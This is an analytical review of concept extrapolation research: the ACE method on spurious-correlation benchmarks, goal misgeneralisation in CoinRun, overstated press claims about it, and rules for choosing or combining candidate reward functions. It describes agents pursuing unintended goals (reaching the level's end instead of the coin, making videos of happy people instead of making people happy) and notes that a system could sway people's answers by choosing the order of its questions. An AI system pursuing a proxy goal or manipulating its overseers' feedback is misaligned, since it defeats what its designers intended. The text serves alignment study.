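| Dataset | Intended concept | Rival concept | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in four tight clusters | One coordinate | The other coordinate | Evenly divided |
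| Digit joined to clothing | Top or bottom | Zero or one | Evenly divided |
| Digit joined to vehicle | Car or truck | Zero or one | Evenly divided |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 40% land birds on water, 10% water birds on land |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 49% dark-haired women, 1% blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether two sentences contradict each other | Whether there is a negation word | 47% contradictions without negation, 3% other pairs with negation |

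MultiNLI is the only text dataset of the six. In the labelled data, every contradictory pair of sentences contains a negation word and no other pair does, so a classifier that looks for negation gets every label right. But sentences can contradict each other without a word such as "not", as in "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop stays shut all morning".

Daniels and colleagues tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and repeated the training from three random starts. They compared DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training with two versions of ACE, which had total bounds of 0.1 (ACE 0.1) and 0.5 (ACE 0.5). Their main measure was the improvement over ordinary training in average accuracy on the two concepts. They plotted the results without giving the numbers, so ACE's exact lead on each dataset is hard to state.

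ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was fairly close to the true mix rate and no higher than it. This favours ACE 0.1 when conflicts are rare and ACE 0.5 when they make up at least half of the target data. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy as the mix rate moved away from the rate each assumes. ACE's practical advantage is that one setting covers a range of mix rates, since a bound of 0.5 is valid at three of the five, whereas D-BAT's assumption holds at only one.

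A bound that is too high forces errors. Suppose the concepts conflict on 10% of the target data and the bound is 0.5. To bring the target loss to zero, the heads have to disagree on about half of the examples. On at least 40% of the examples, the heads then disagree where the concepts agree, so one head must be wrong. Their average accuracy on this data can be at most 80%. Two copies of the background classifier would average 95%, by the formula $1 - r/2$, so fully satisfying the loss would give a worse result than not trying to separate the concepts. Training on the source labels and raising the bound gradually both limit these errors.

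The results were somewhat different for worst-group accuracy on the intended concept. On Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat every other method across the mix rates, including those below its bound. This may be because the concepts usually conflict in the worst group, and a high bound puts more training pressure on such examples. If so, an engineer who cares most about rare cases might accept a bound that is slightly too high, with somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary cases.

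DivDis had an odd advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA. It learned the intended concept better than the rival one, even though the labels fit both equally well and ordinary training prefers the rival. A test that scored only bird type or hair colour would therefore make DivDis look better at separating concepts than it was. On CelebA, its assumption also does not hold at a mix rate of 50%. At a mix rate of 75%, 92% of the people have dark hair and 80% are men or women of the more common gender in that data. If hair colour and gender were unrelated, they would conflict on

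$$0.92 \times 0.80 + 0.08 \times 0.20 \approx 0.75$$

of the photographs, which is the actual rate. DivDis's best mix rate thus depends on how common each class is, which an engineer without target labels may not know either.

Two features of the comparison probably favoured ACE. First, Daniels and colleagues chose every method's settings by total validation loss, since the problem rules out using target labels, and this loss tracks accuracy much more reliably for ACE than for the other two methods. Second, D-BAT has to train its models separately, so the researchers gave each one half the batch size and half the number of epochs to keep the total amount of training similar. For images, that meant two and a half passes through the data instead of five.

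### Waterbirds with exceptions in the labelled data

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which some labelled birds appear on the wrong background. These exceptions help a classifier that relies on the bird, but they hinder a head meant to learn the background, because both heads are trained on the bird labels, which are wrong for the background concept on every exception. The table shows accuracy with the spread across training runs.

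| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 70.9 ± 2.3% | 90.7 ± 1.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 67.7 ± 8.1% | 72.9 ± 1.3% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 53.9 ± 12.8% | 74.0 ± 3.6% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% | 63.1 ± 2.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 33.1 ± 23.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% |

ACE 0.5 improved on ordinary training by about 8 points in average accuracy and 20 points in worst-group accuracy. Its worst-group lead over DivDis is 3.2 points, while DivDis's results varied by 8.1. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE's worst-group accuracy as "substantially higher" in one place and "comparable" in another, and "comparable" is the better description given this much variation.

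The difference in background accuracy is much clearer, at nearly 18 points with little variation. DivDis classified birds well but backgrounds poorly, while ACE 0.5 classified both well. This matters little to someone who only wants to recognise birds. It matters more for the kind of monitoring software Aligned AI had in mind, because an engineer has to see clearly what the rival concept is.

ACE 0.1 did much worse, although its bound was valid, and its worst-group accuracy was hardly above that of ordinary training. About half of the target photographs break the pattern, so a bound of 0.1 leaves most of the useful ones out of each update. An engineer who chooses a very low bound to be safe may therefore end up with a classifier that still fails on photographs that break the pattern.

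In another test, the researchers gave one head bird labels and the other background labels. D-BAT's bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and ACE 0.5's background accuracy rose from 90.7% to 94.8%. ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 66.9% for DivDis. This test is easier than the problem concept extrapolation is meant to solve, because someone has already identified the rival concept.

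The methods might also rank differently with another network. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best network with the second-best, DivDis and D-BAT lost 10 to 20 points, at least three times the gap between ACE 0.5 and DivDis in the worst group.

### What the researchers supplied

Training does not reveal which head has learned which concept, so Daniels and colleagues used the labelled test data to match them. This is a mild shortcut when the heads have separated the concepts cleanly, since one labelled photograph of a land bird on water would usually be enough to match them. It helps the scores more when the separation is poor, because the researchers could pick whichever matching scored higher. The results therefore show how good the best available classifier was, without accounting for the effort of choosing it or the chance of choosing wrongly.

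The researchers also knew there were two concepts, and they trained two heads. Each dataset was built or filtered so that exactly one known rival concept fitted the labels perfectly. Real labels might fit three or four concepts. A pneumothorax classifier could rely on the chest drain, the type of scanner or the patient's position, and two heads would be too few to give each its own classifier. The reader who compared HappyFaces to clustering made a related point, that preparing for every possible split would take more than two classifiers.

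The researchers put conflicts in all the target data, and without any, ACE would have nothing to select. More labelled data may not help in that case either. For methods that compare labelled environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that the right features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the environments do not differ measurably in how the misleading feature behaves. It also predicts that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones. Seeking variety also seems sensible when collecting unlabelled data for ACE, since 100 photographs from a new kind of place may contain more conflicts than 10,000 from a familiar one.

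ACE's tests also used plenty of target data, with 64 unlabelled images in every batch. Aligned AI said in 2022 that it eventually aimed to detect the ambiguity from a single image, or even from one the system had only imagined. None of the 2025 experiments came near this goal. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* studies very small amounts of target data in a different setting, with labelled examples from several sources. Its method trains one classifier to do well on the worst of a set of plausible target distributions. Compared with ordinary training, it improved accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on coloured digits. These figures are not comparable with ACE's, because the labelled data differ and the method does not try to recover the rival concept.

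The bound was another piece of outside knowledge. The main experiments used fixed values of 0.1 and 0.5, which made it possible to compare the effects of right and wrong bounds. An engineer without such knowledge would have to choose a bound from validation loss, using a rule that the researchers tuned while they could see the correct answers.

As of December 2026, no group outside the original team appears to have published a replication of the ACE results. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and the experiments used only three random starts per condition, which is few for methods whose scores can vary by 10 points or more between runs. The independent evidence so far concerns DivDis and D-BAT. It supports Daniels and colleagues' explanation of why those methods fail at the wrong mix rate, but does not test whether ACE keeps its advantage when other people choose the data, the network and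 the bound.

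## Inferring a new reward function in the game CoinRun

The image and text tests each ended with a pair of classifiers. An agent must not only find the right concept but also pursue it in a setting where it receives no reward. In 2023, two years before ACE's loss function was published, Armstrong and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in CoinRun, the game where agents learn to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin.

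### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether skills learned on some levels carry over to others. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching any obstacle kills the character. Only the coin gives a reward. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

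The designers kept the game simple enough for existing algorithms to play almost perfectly, given enough levels and training time. This makes it convenient for studying goals, because when a well-trained agent misses a coin, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random spot that the character could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

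An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten separate training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the trained agents scored almost the same as before, so the agents had evidently just run into the coins they collected.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agents were pursuing instead. Their method trains two parts of the agent, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The researchers changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. So the rewards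 had been consistent with at least three goals (touching the coin, standing at the wall and moving right), and the actor and critic had each learned a different wrong one.

Designers who know about the problem in advance have a simple remedy, which is to vary the coin's position in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (2,000 levels in a set of 100,000), the failure became much rarer, and moving the coin in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by letting the coin lie 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, after which their agents could find coins anywhere. A little variety is not always enough, though, as the cheese-seeking agents in the maze showed.

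Moving some of the coins makes the spurious correlation imperfect, but this fix only works if someone thinks of it beforehand and can provide rewards in the altered levels. Armstrong and colleagues ruled it out by keeping the coin in the same place in every level where the agent received a reward.

### From 50 unrewarded levels to a new reward

Armstrong and colleagues began the same way, with 100,000 rewarded levels and 200 million time steps. This gave them source data consisting of rewarded and unrewarded situations. A single image does not show which way the character is moving, so each example used the images from the two previous states. A bar along the top encoded the agent's action as a shade of grey.

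The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly to the right, received no reward, and saved the first 50 time steps of each level. That gives at most 2,500 time steps of target data, a tiny amount compared with the original training.

ACE compared these images with the source data and produced two candidate reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues did not describe how it did this, but the problem has the same structure as the one with cows and camels:

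| What the image shows | In the source data? | Reward for reaching the right-hand end | Reward for getting the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character touching a coin at the right-hand end | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Character on its way, not touching a coin | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Character touching a coin in the middle of the level | No | 0 | 1 |
| Character at the right-hand end, coin somewhere else | No | 1 | 0 |

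The first reward function ACE produced, $R_0$, corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the second, $R_1$, to getting the coin. $R_0$ still combined "standing at the wall" with "moving as far right as possible", because the wall was still at the right-hand end in the new levels and the target data could not separate the two. This did no harm here because the designers wanted neither.

This problem looks harder than the image benchmarks in one respect, because both functions give 0 for most of a level, when the character is neither touching a coin nor at the end. Suppose the character touched a misplaced coin in 20 of the 50 levels, and one saved time step showed each contact. Only 20 of the 2,500 time steps, or 0.8%, would then belong in the third row of the table. DivDis and D-BAT assume far higher mix rates, so they wouldn't suit such data unless someone filtered it first. Even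 for ACE, a bound of 0.1 would probably be too high. Disagreements would be more common if Armstrong and colleagues picked out certain images, or if their reward functions also gave high scores to situations close to the goal, but it's unclear from their paper whether either is true.

A person then looked at two images, each with a high score under a different function, and chose the one that showed what the designers wanted. Choosing between two equally likely options provides one bit of information, which was enough because ACE had already reduced the possibilities to two. With eight candidates, a person would need to provide three bits.

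With $R_1$ selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins. It used its own estimate of $R_1$ as the reward and never received the game's real rewards. The first stage had been 2,000 times as long. The agent could already run, jump and dodge, so it presumably had to learn little more than where to go.

Armstrong and colleagues also made a "prudent" agent that did not use the person's answer. It maximised the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$, a simple conservative combination.

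### What "four-fold" compares

The researchers tested their agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. They compared the agents with a baseline that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline | Gain as a multiple of the standard agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
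| Right-moving baseline | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 1.0 |
| Prudent agent, averaging both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 2.7 |
| ACE agent, after the person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 4.5 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result "a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". They are comparing gains over the baseline, 16.20 percentage points against the standard agent's 3.63. The success rate itself rose by about a fifth, from 59.13% to 71.70%, and the share of missed coins fell by a little under a third, from 40.87% to 28.30%.

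Subtracting a baseline makes sense because running blindly to the right already gets more than half the coins, but the ratio of two gains is unstable when one of them is so small. If the baseline had scored 58%, the same two agents would have gained 13.70 and 1.13 points, and the improvement would have been twelve-fold. With a baseline of 50%, it would have been 2.4-fold. A slightly better or worse way of running right could shift the baseline by that much.

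This baseline also differs from the ACE agent in two ways, since it neither looks for the coin nor avoids danger. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's extra 3.63 points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. If so, the standard agent is the better baseline, because it plays skilfully but ignores the coin. The ACE agent scored 12.57 points more than the standard agent. The prudent agent got 6.29 of those points from the unlabelled levels, with no human answer, and the person's choice added the other 6.28.

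The prudent agent's lower score may also be partly due to how CoinRun levels end. Under the game's usual rules, taking the coin ends the level, so an agent that takes a coin halfway along can't collect the reward for reaching the end. To get both rewards, it has to run to the end first and then come back, which exposes it to more obstacles. The researchers don't discuss this possibility.

The differences between the four agents are too large to be due to chance in the choice of test levels. With 50,000 levels, the standard error of each score is only about 0.2 percentage points. However, running the whole procedure again could yield a better or worse version of $R_1$, and the published scores are not enough to estimate how much that would change the result. Armstrong and colleagues gave no error bars and did not report repeated runs, whereas Shah and colleagues averaged over ten runs.

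Another gap is that only the ACE agent practised on levels with moved coins. The researchers could have tested whether this practice mattered by giving the standard agent the same 100,000 extra steps, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Such a short period of practice probably accounts for little of the gain, but the test would not have taken much compute.

### Evidence that the goal changed

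The agents' behaviour on particular levels is more convincing than the scores. In one level, the standard agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin visible behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back and took the coin. Getting better at dodging monsters would not explain why it turned round.

In another level, monsters stood near the coin. The standard agent stayed on the left and made no progress, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and won before the monsters got close. Jumping to the coin was the right move only if the coin was the goal, because an agent heading for the far end would still have had to get past the monsters.

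Armstrong and colleagues picked these levels as illustrations and did not count how often such behaviour occurred. It would have been useful to know, for example, how often each agent turned back after passing a coin. Langosco and colleagues' test with the permeable wall was stronger in this respect, since it gave the same result all 114 times.

The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues counted only whether the agent got the coin, so the score does not show whether it died on the way, got stuck, or pursued an inaccurate version of $R_1$. Langosco and colleagues counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralisation.

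"Concept extrapolation" acknowledges that its scores look quite different from those in the original study. One of that study's authors confirmed to the researchers that it had used a different baseline, and considered their scoring method reasonable. The two sets of scores are still not directly comparable.

The most informative missing figure is the score of an agent trained with real rewards on the same kind of level. If that agent got 75% of the coins, the inferred reward would be nearly as good as the real one, and most of the coins still missed would be due to the game's difficulty. If it got 95%, the inferred reward would be a rather poor substitute.

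### Did the experiment solve goal misgeneralisation?

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) concludes more modestly than its title suggests, describing success in one test environment as "a good start". The experiment supports this modest conclusion. The agent's rewards had fitted two goals, and it recovered both with the help of unrewarded experience. It pursued the intended goal much more often once a person had pointed it out.

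Whether the agent did this without new reward information depends on whether the person's choice between the two images counts. The game gave the agent no rewards in the new levels, but that choice told it which reward function was correct, which the source and target data could not reveal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that the agent will eventually be able to make the choice itself, and leave that to later papers. To do so, the agent would need a further assumption about what designers tend to want.

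The recordings from the new levels might also have leaked a little information about the reward. A CoinRun level normally ends when the character takes the coin but not when it reaches the wall, so a recording that stops early could hint at which of the two matters. Armstrong and colleagues state that the agent got no reward information in the new levels, "either explicitly or implicitly", but do not explain how they handled these endings. Death also ends a level, so the hint would have been weak at best.

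CoinRun may also be easier than other problems. A coin is a distinct object that a person recognises at once in a picture. The target levels cleanly separated two simple goals, and the researchers knew what those goals were. They also knew that the coin would move, and could collect 50 levels where it had moved. Designers who know that much could often fix the problem during training, as Langosco and colleagues did by changing 2% of their levels. ACE's advantage is greatest when unlabelled examples are plentiful but labelling them with rewards would take a lot of work.

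Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, agents asked only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

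This finding helps explain why unlabelled data matter. While the coin lay at the right-hand end of every level, the agent could earn its reward without representing the coin separately, so it had no reason to be uncertain when the coin was elsewhere. A procedure that looks for rival goals only in what the trained agent already represents would probably miss the coin too. ACE instead worked from the original images and new ones in which the coin was not at the end of the level. Both methods relied on a person, but a supervisor has to be available whenever Trinh and colleagues' agent needs help, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent asked one question and then played 50,000 levels without asking another.

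### The announcement, the patent application and later work

Aligned AI publicly described the result in stronger terms than its researchers had used in their conclusion. In a press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, the company claimed to be the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark. It also said ACE works out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would", without mentioning the person who chose between the two images.

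CoinRun has no pass mark, so it is unclear what surpassing it would mean. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied DivDis or similar methods to an agent that learns from rewards. The company was therefore ahead, but few others had tried this.

Kahn (2023) also left out the human choice when covering the result for Fortune in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*. Kahn wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses and then tests which one better accounts for the new data, but the unrewarded levels could not favour either hypothesis, and a person chose the coin. Kahn also described 59% as the score of the previous best software, but it was the score of Armstrong and colleagues' own standard agent, which had no protection against goal misgeneralisation.

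The article is more useful on how much data ACE needed. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 levels, and that the company wanted to reduce the number until the system could find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data. The article compared this with a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road away from a crossing. A car in that situation has no time to gather even 25 examples and nobody to ask. The CoinRun experiment is closer to a product that engineers can take out of use and update after its surroundings change.

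Aligned AI had commercial reasons to keep the method private. Kahn reported that the company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and was seeking a patent on ACE. Daniels and colleagues still described ACE as "patent pending" in September 2025, though by then they had published a loss function.

Their 2025 paper does not strengthen the evidence from the game. They cite goal misgeneralisation as a reason for the work, and four of them had also worked on the CoinRun paper, but they tested only image and text classifiers and do not cite the 2023 result. In the test closest to agents, a model checks whether an agent has tampered with measurements. That model evaluates what another system has done and does not have to turn a concept into a goal and act on it.

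The evidence for the failure itself is good. Langosco and colleagues released the code for their altered game and for training the agents, and Shah and colleagues reproduced the result with a different algorithm. The 2023 ACE paper does not link to any code. Someone repeating its experiment could now combine the public version of the game with the 2025 loss function, but would have to decide how to select the images, what bound to set and how to turn a classifier's output into a reward. If the attempt failed, it would be hard to tell whether ACE or one of those decisions was the cause.

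## Choosing among candidate reward functions

A person chose the CoinRun agent's new goal by picking one of two images. ACE had already produced two complete reward functions, so this choice eliminated one of them and settled every other case where they conflict.

If no person chooses among the candidate reward functions, a prior or another program could choose one, or the agent could follow a plan that scores fairly well under several of them.

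### Asking a person

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve a list of candidates. A person who has to pick one of $n$ may therefore need to give

$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

answers even when the questions are ideal, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is four answers for 16 candidates, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. The 16,384 classifiers that fit the half-digit images would need only 14.

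Reaching this minimum requires questions that split the remaining candidates evenly. Suppose instead that each of 1,000 candidates differs from the rest in just one situation, and that this situation is different for each candidate. A question about one of those situations will usually eliminate only one candidate, so the person might have to answer 999 questions. Wrong answers also increase the number of questions needed. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer carries about 0.53 bits of information, and choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about 19 answers even with ideal questions.

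It may also be hard to ask a person the question at all. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who likes the idea of concept extrapolation, pointed out that an engineer can print an image classifier's disputed pictures and show them to someone. A more advanced system might find that two very complicated abstract concepts no longer coincide, and Byrnes did not know how to write code that would ask a person about that. The system could use its own intelligence to work out how to ask, if it wanted to learn what people meant. But then the asking would depend on that motivation, so it could not be an independent safeguard on it.

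Designers could avoid some of this by showing people consequences instead of concepts. If two reward functions recommend different plans, a person can compare the plans. This fails when people can't see the difference between the outcomes. In one of Armstrong's examples, a system is trained on videos of happy people, and the rewards fit both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans". A video of a happy person looks the same under either goal, so people would have to trust the system's report of whether anyone had really stood in front of the camera.

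Armstrong told Filan that asking people is "ultimately not going to work" as systems become more capable. One alternative he mentioned is to extend human feedback towards an idealised version. But he also observed that feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards what people really value. To always know when to trust people's answers, a system would therefore already need to know much about what they value.

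### Simplicity and preferences about preferences

An agent can use a prior to choose between candidates without asking any questions. A prior based on simplicity, the obvious choice, may well favour the wrong goal. The video goal fits the training data perfectly, and Armstrong expects it to rank above the goal of human happiness. His 2019 post, *When Goodharting is optimal*, gives a general reason. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Simple proxies tend to leave out important parts of what people want, so penalising complexity makes the ideal reward function less probable than unsuitable ones.

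Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a more basic limit. They considered a system that tries to infer a person's reward function $R$ from the person's behaviour. Between the two stands a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If $\pi$ is the policy the person follows, then

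$$p(R) = \pi$$

The system can observe $\pi$ but has to infer both $p$ and $R$. Suppose a woman orders tea instead of coffee every morning. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She prefers tea and chooses well |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She prefers coffee and always chooses badly |
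| Orders tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | She has no preference |

More observation cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Simplicity does not separate them either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function together. Turning the first explanation into the second adds only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. This lengthens the program very little, however complicated the person is, so a reward function and its negative are always about equally simple.

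A realistic explanation, in which the woman has preferences and makes particular mistakes, is probably longer than any of the three. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer but do not prove it. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that makes the right explanation very short, but they would already have to know that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that it cannot deduce from observations.

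Their result applies only partly to concept extrapolation. Designers supply labels and rewards deliberately, and a system that treats them as showing what the designers want is already making a normative assumption. The source data rule out a candidate that reverses the goal everywhere, but not one that reverses it only in the new environment, where there are no labels.

Armstrong also wants to use meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish not to want cigarettes, for instance, and a system could count that wish against a candidate that values smoking. But the system must then assume that what people say about their preferences reflects what they value, which Armstrong accepts is another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, so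 a system that chose the order could influence the answers.

### A language model as judge

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it might be able to stand in for the person. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date. They used the maze in which the cheese lies somewhere in a region at the top right, and trained an agent for two-thirds of its 75 million steps. They then gave the language model 300 of the agent's runs and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, the response noted that the training mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

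Nait El Barj and Sautory next recorded the agent in 158 mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. It chose the second run 56% of the time and the first 43%, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a new reward function on these preferences and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

The new reward function improved the agent's performance at seven of the ten reported region sizes and made no difference at the other three. The language model was 77% accurate at judging whether a path reached the cheese, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge may be less skilled than the agent it supervises.

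But the researchers' instructions stated that the mouse should get to the cheese, so the model did not have to choose between the cheese and the corner. A newer model would surely judge paths more accurately, but with the same instructions it still wouldn't have to infer the goal. A proper test would show the model only the original training mazes and rewards, and ask which goal the designers probably had in mind.

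The method also gave no benefit at the smallest region size, where the cheese was always in the corner. The agent finished its training in mazes where both goals led to the same behaviour, so a better reward function could not correct what it learned there. The ACE agent in CoinRun, by contrast, trained on levels where the coin had moved. Choosing the right reward function is not enough if the agent never uses it in situations where the candidates differ.

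### Happy humans and videos of happy humans

If nobody can choose reliably, an agent can try to do reasonably well under every candidate. Suppose a system has 100 units of resources. It spends $x$ of them on making humans happy and the rest on making videos of happy humans. Happiness costs ten times as much as video, so the two candidate reward functions are

$$R_1 = \frac{x}{10} \qquad\qquad R_2 = 100 - x$$

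Four ways of combining them give four different plans:

| What the system does | Units spent on humans | $R_1$ (humans) | $R_2$ (videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Maximises the lower score | 90.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Minimises the largest regret | 9.1 | 0.9 | 90.9 |
| Maximises the sum of logarithms | 50 | 5 | 50 |

Each unit moved from videos to humans lowers $R_2$ by 1 and raises $R_1$ by only 0.1. This lowers the average, so the system makes only videos.

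The lower score is highest when the two scores are equal, because otherwise the system could raise the lower one by moving resources towards it. Setting $x/10 = 100 - x$ gives $x \approx 90.9$.

Regret is the gap between the score a plan achieves and the best achievable score under the same reward function. The best scores are 10 for humans and 100 for videos, so the regrets are $10 - x/10$ and $x$, which are equal at $x \approx 9.1$. The system devotes little to humans because failing them completely gives a regret of 10, while making no videos gives a regret of 100.

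Armstrong suggests using the sum of logarithms, $\log R_1 + \log R_2$. A logarithm responds to proportional changes, so one more unit adds about $1/x$ to the first term or $1/(100-x)$ to the second, and these gains are equal at $x = 50$. The logarithm also falls without limit as a score approaches zero, which prevents the system from abandoning humans altogether. The outcome includes both many pointless videos and many happy people.

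In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong defends averaging the candidates under certain conditions. In his example, one candidate gives a robot reward on a left-hand square and another gives it reward on a right-hand square. If the left-hand candidate is slightly more probable, averaging keeps the robot on the left forever, which looks foolish. But if people must agree to a rule before learning which candidate is more probable, Armstrong argues that even someone who cares only about the right-hand square should accept averaging, because a robot that alternates wastes turns moving between the squares.

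Averaging goes wrong when the ideal reward function is unusually improbable or takes more resources to satisfy than its rivals. In the happy-humans case, it takes ten times as much. Armstrong's remedy is to put the candidates on a common scale, although he says no standard way to do this is perfect. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and the candidates are equally probable, their average is 0.5 for every value of $x$. With the slightest difference in probability, all the resources go to the more probable candidate.

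What people value usually has diminishing returns, which removes this sensitivity to small changes. Twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than a balance of both. The sum of logarithms is twice the average of two reward functions with diminishing returns.

Armstrong took this further in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), arguing that any good reason for maximising the lowest score can be included in a weighted average instead, where the system can also weigh it against other gains. Suppose $R_1$ is at 1 and $R_2$ is at 100. A system that maximises only the lowest score would let $R_2$ fall to 2 for a one-in-a-million chance of raising $R_1$ to 1.1.

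A reader replied with the example of a driver crossing a field where an opponent has placed landmines. Planning for the worst case makes sense there because the opponent picks the worst places for the driver. Designers do not choose their goals to defeat the agent, so the argument for worst-case planning is weaker when the agent is choosing among candidate reward functions.

### Why the scale and the zero point matter

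Multiplying $R_1$ by 20 does not change which plans it scores above others, and neither does adding 5 to it. Yet both changes can alter the combined plan. The table gives the units spent on humans:

| What the system does | Original $R_1$ | $R_1$ multiplied by 20 | 5 added to $R_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximises the lower score | 90.9 | 33.3 | 86.4 |
| Minimises the largest regret | 9.1 | 66.7 | 9.1 |
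| Maximises the sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The average and the largest regret depend on scale but not on the zero point, because an added constant raises every plan's score equally and cancels out of any comparison. The sum of logarithms depends on the zero point but not on scale, because multiplying a score by 20 only adds a constant to its logarithm. The lower score depends on both scale and the zero point.

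In CoinRun, both candidate rewards ranged from 0 to 1, so the prudent agent could use a plain average. Learned measures of happiness and video output would not share a scale.

The sum of logarithms needs a meaningful zero, because the choice of zero determines which outcome counts as a total loss. If someone added 10 to $R_1$ instead of 5, the system would spend nothing on humans, because their score would already be high enough without any spending. If people needed 20 units just to survive, it would make sense to put zero there by using $R_1 = x/10 - 2$, and the system would spend 60 units on them. Armstrong's default is a state in which nobody tries to raise or lower either reward, but he admits that such defaults are often subjective.

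Probabilities matter as well. If $R_1$ has probability $p$, the weighted sum is

$$p \log R_1 + (1-p)\log R_2$$

and its maximum is at $x = 100p$. At a probability of 1%, humans get one unit. Leaving out the weights does not avoid the problem, because the number of candidates then has the same effect. If an algorithm produced one reward function for human happiness and nine nearly identical ones for videos, the unweighted sum would give humans 10 units.

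Duplicate candidates don't change the lower score or the largest regret. But the two rules that use them also ignore probability, so one absurd candidate can affect the plan as much as the intended one.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already combined uncertainty about rewards with worst-case planning. They treat the reward function a designer writes down (the proxy reward) as evidence about what the designer wants (the true reward). They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well on the true reward.

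A reward in their model is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass or dirt a robot crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w$ a possible set of true weights. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

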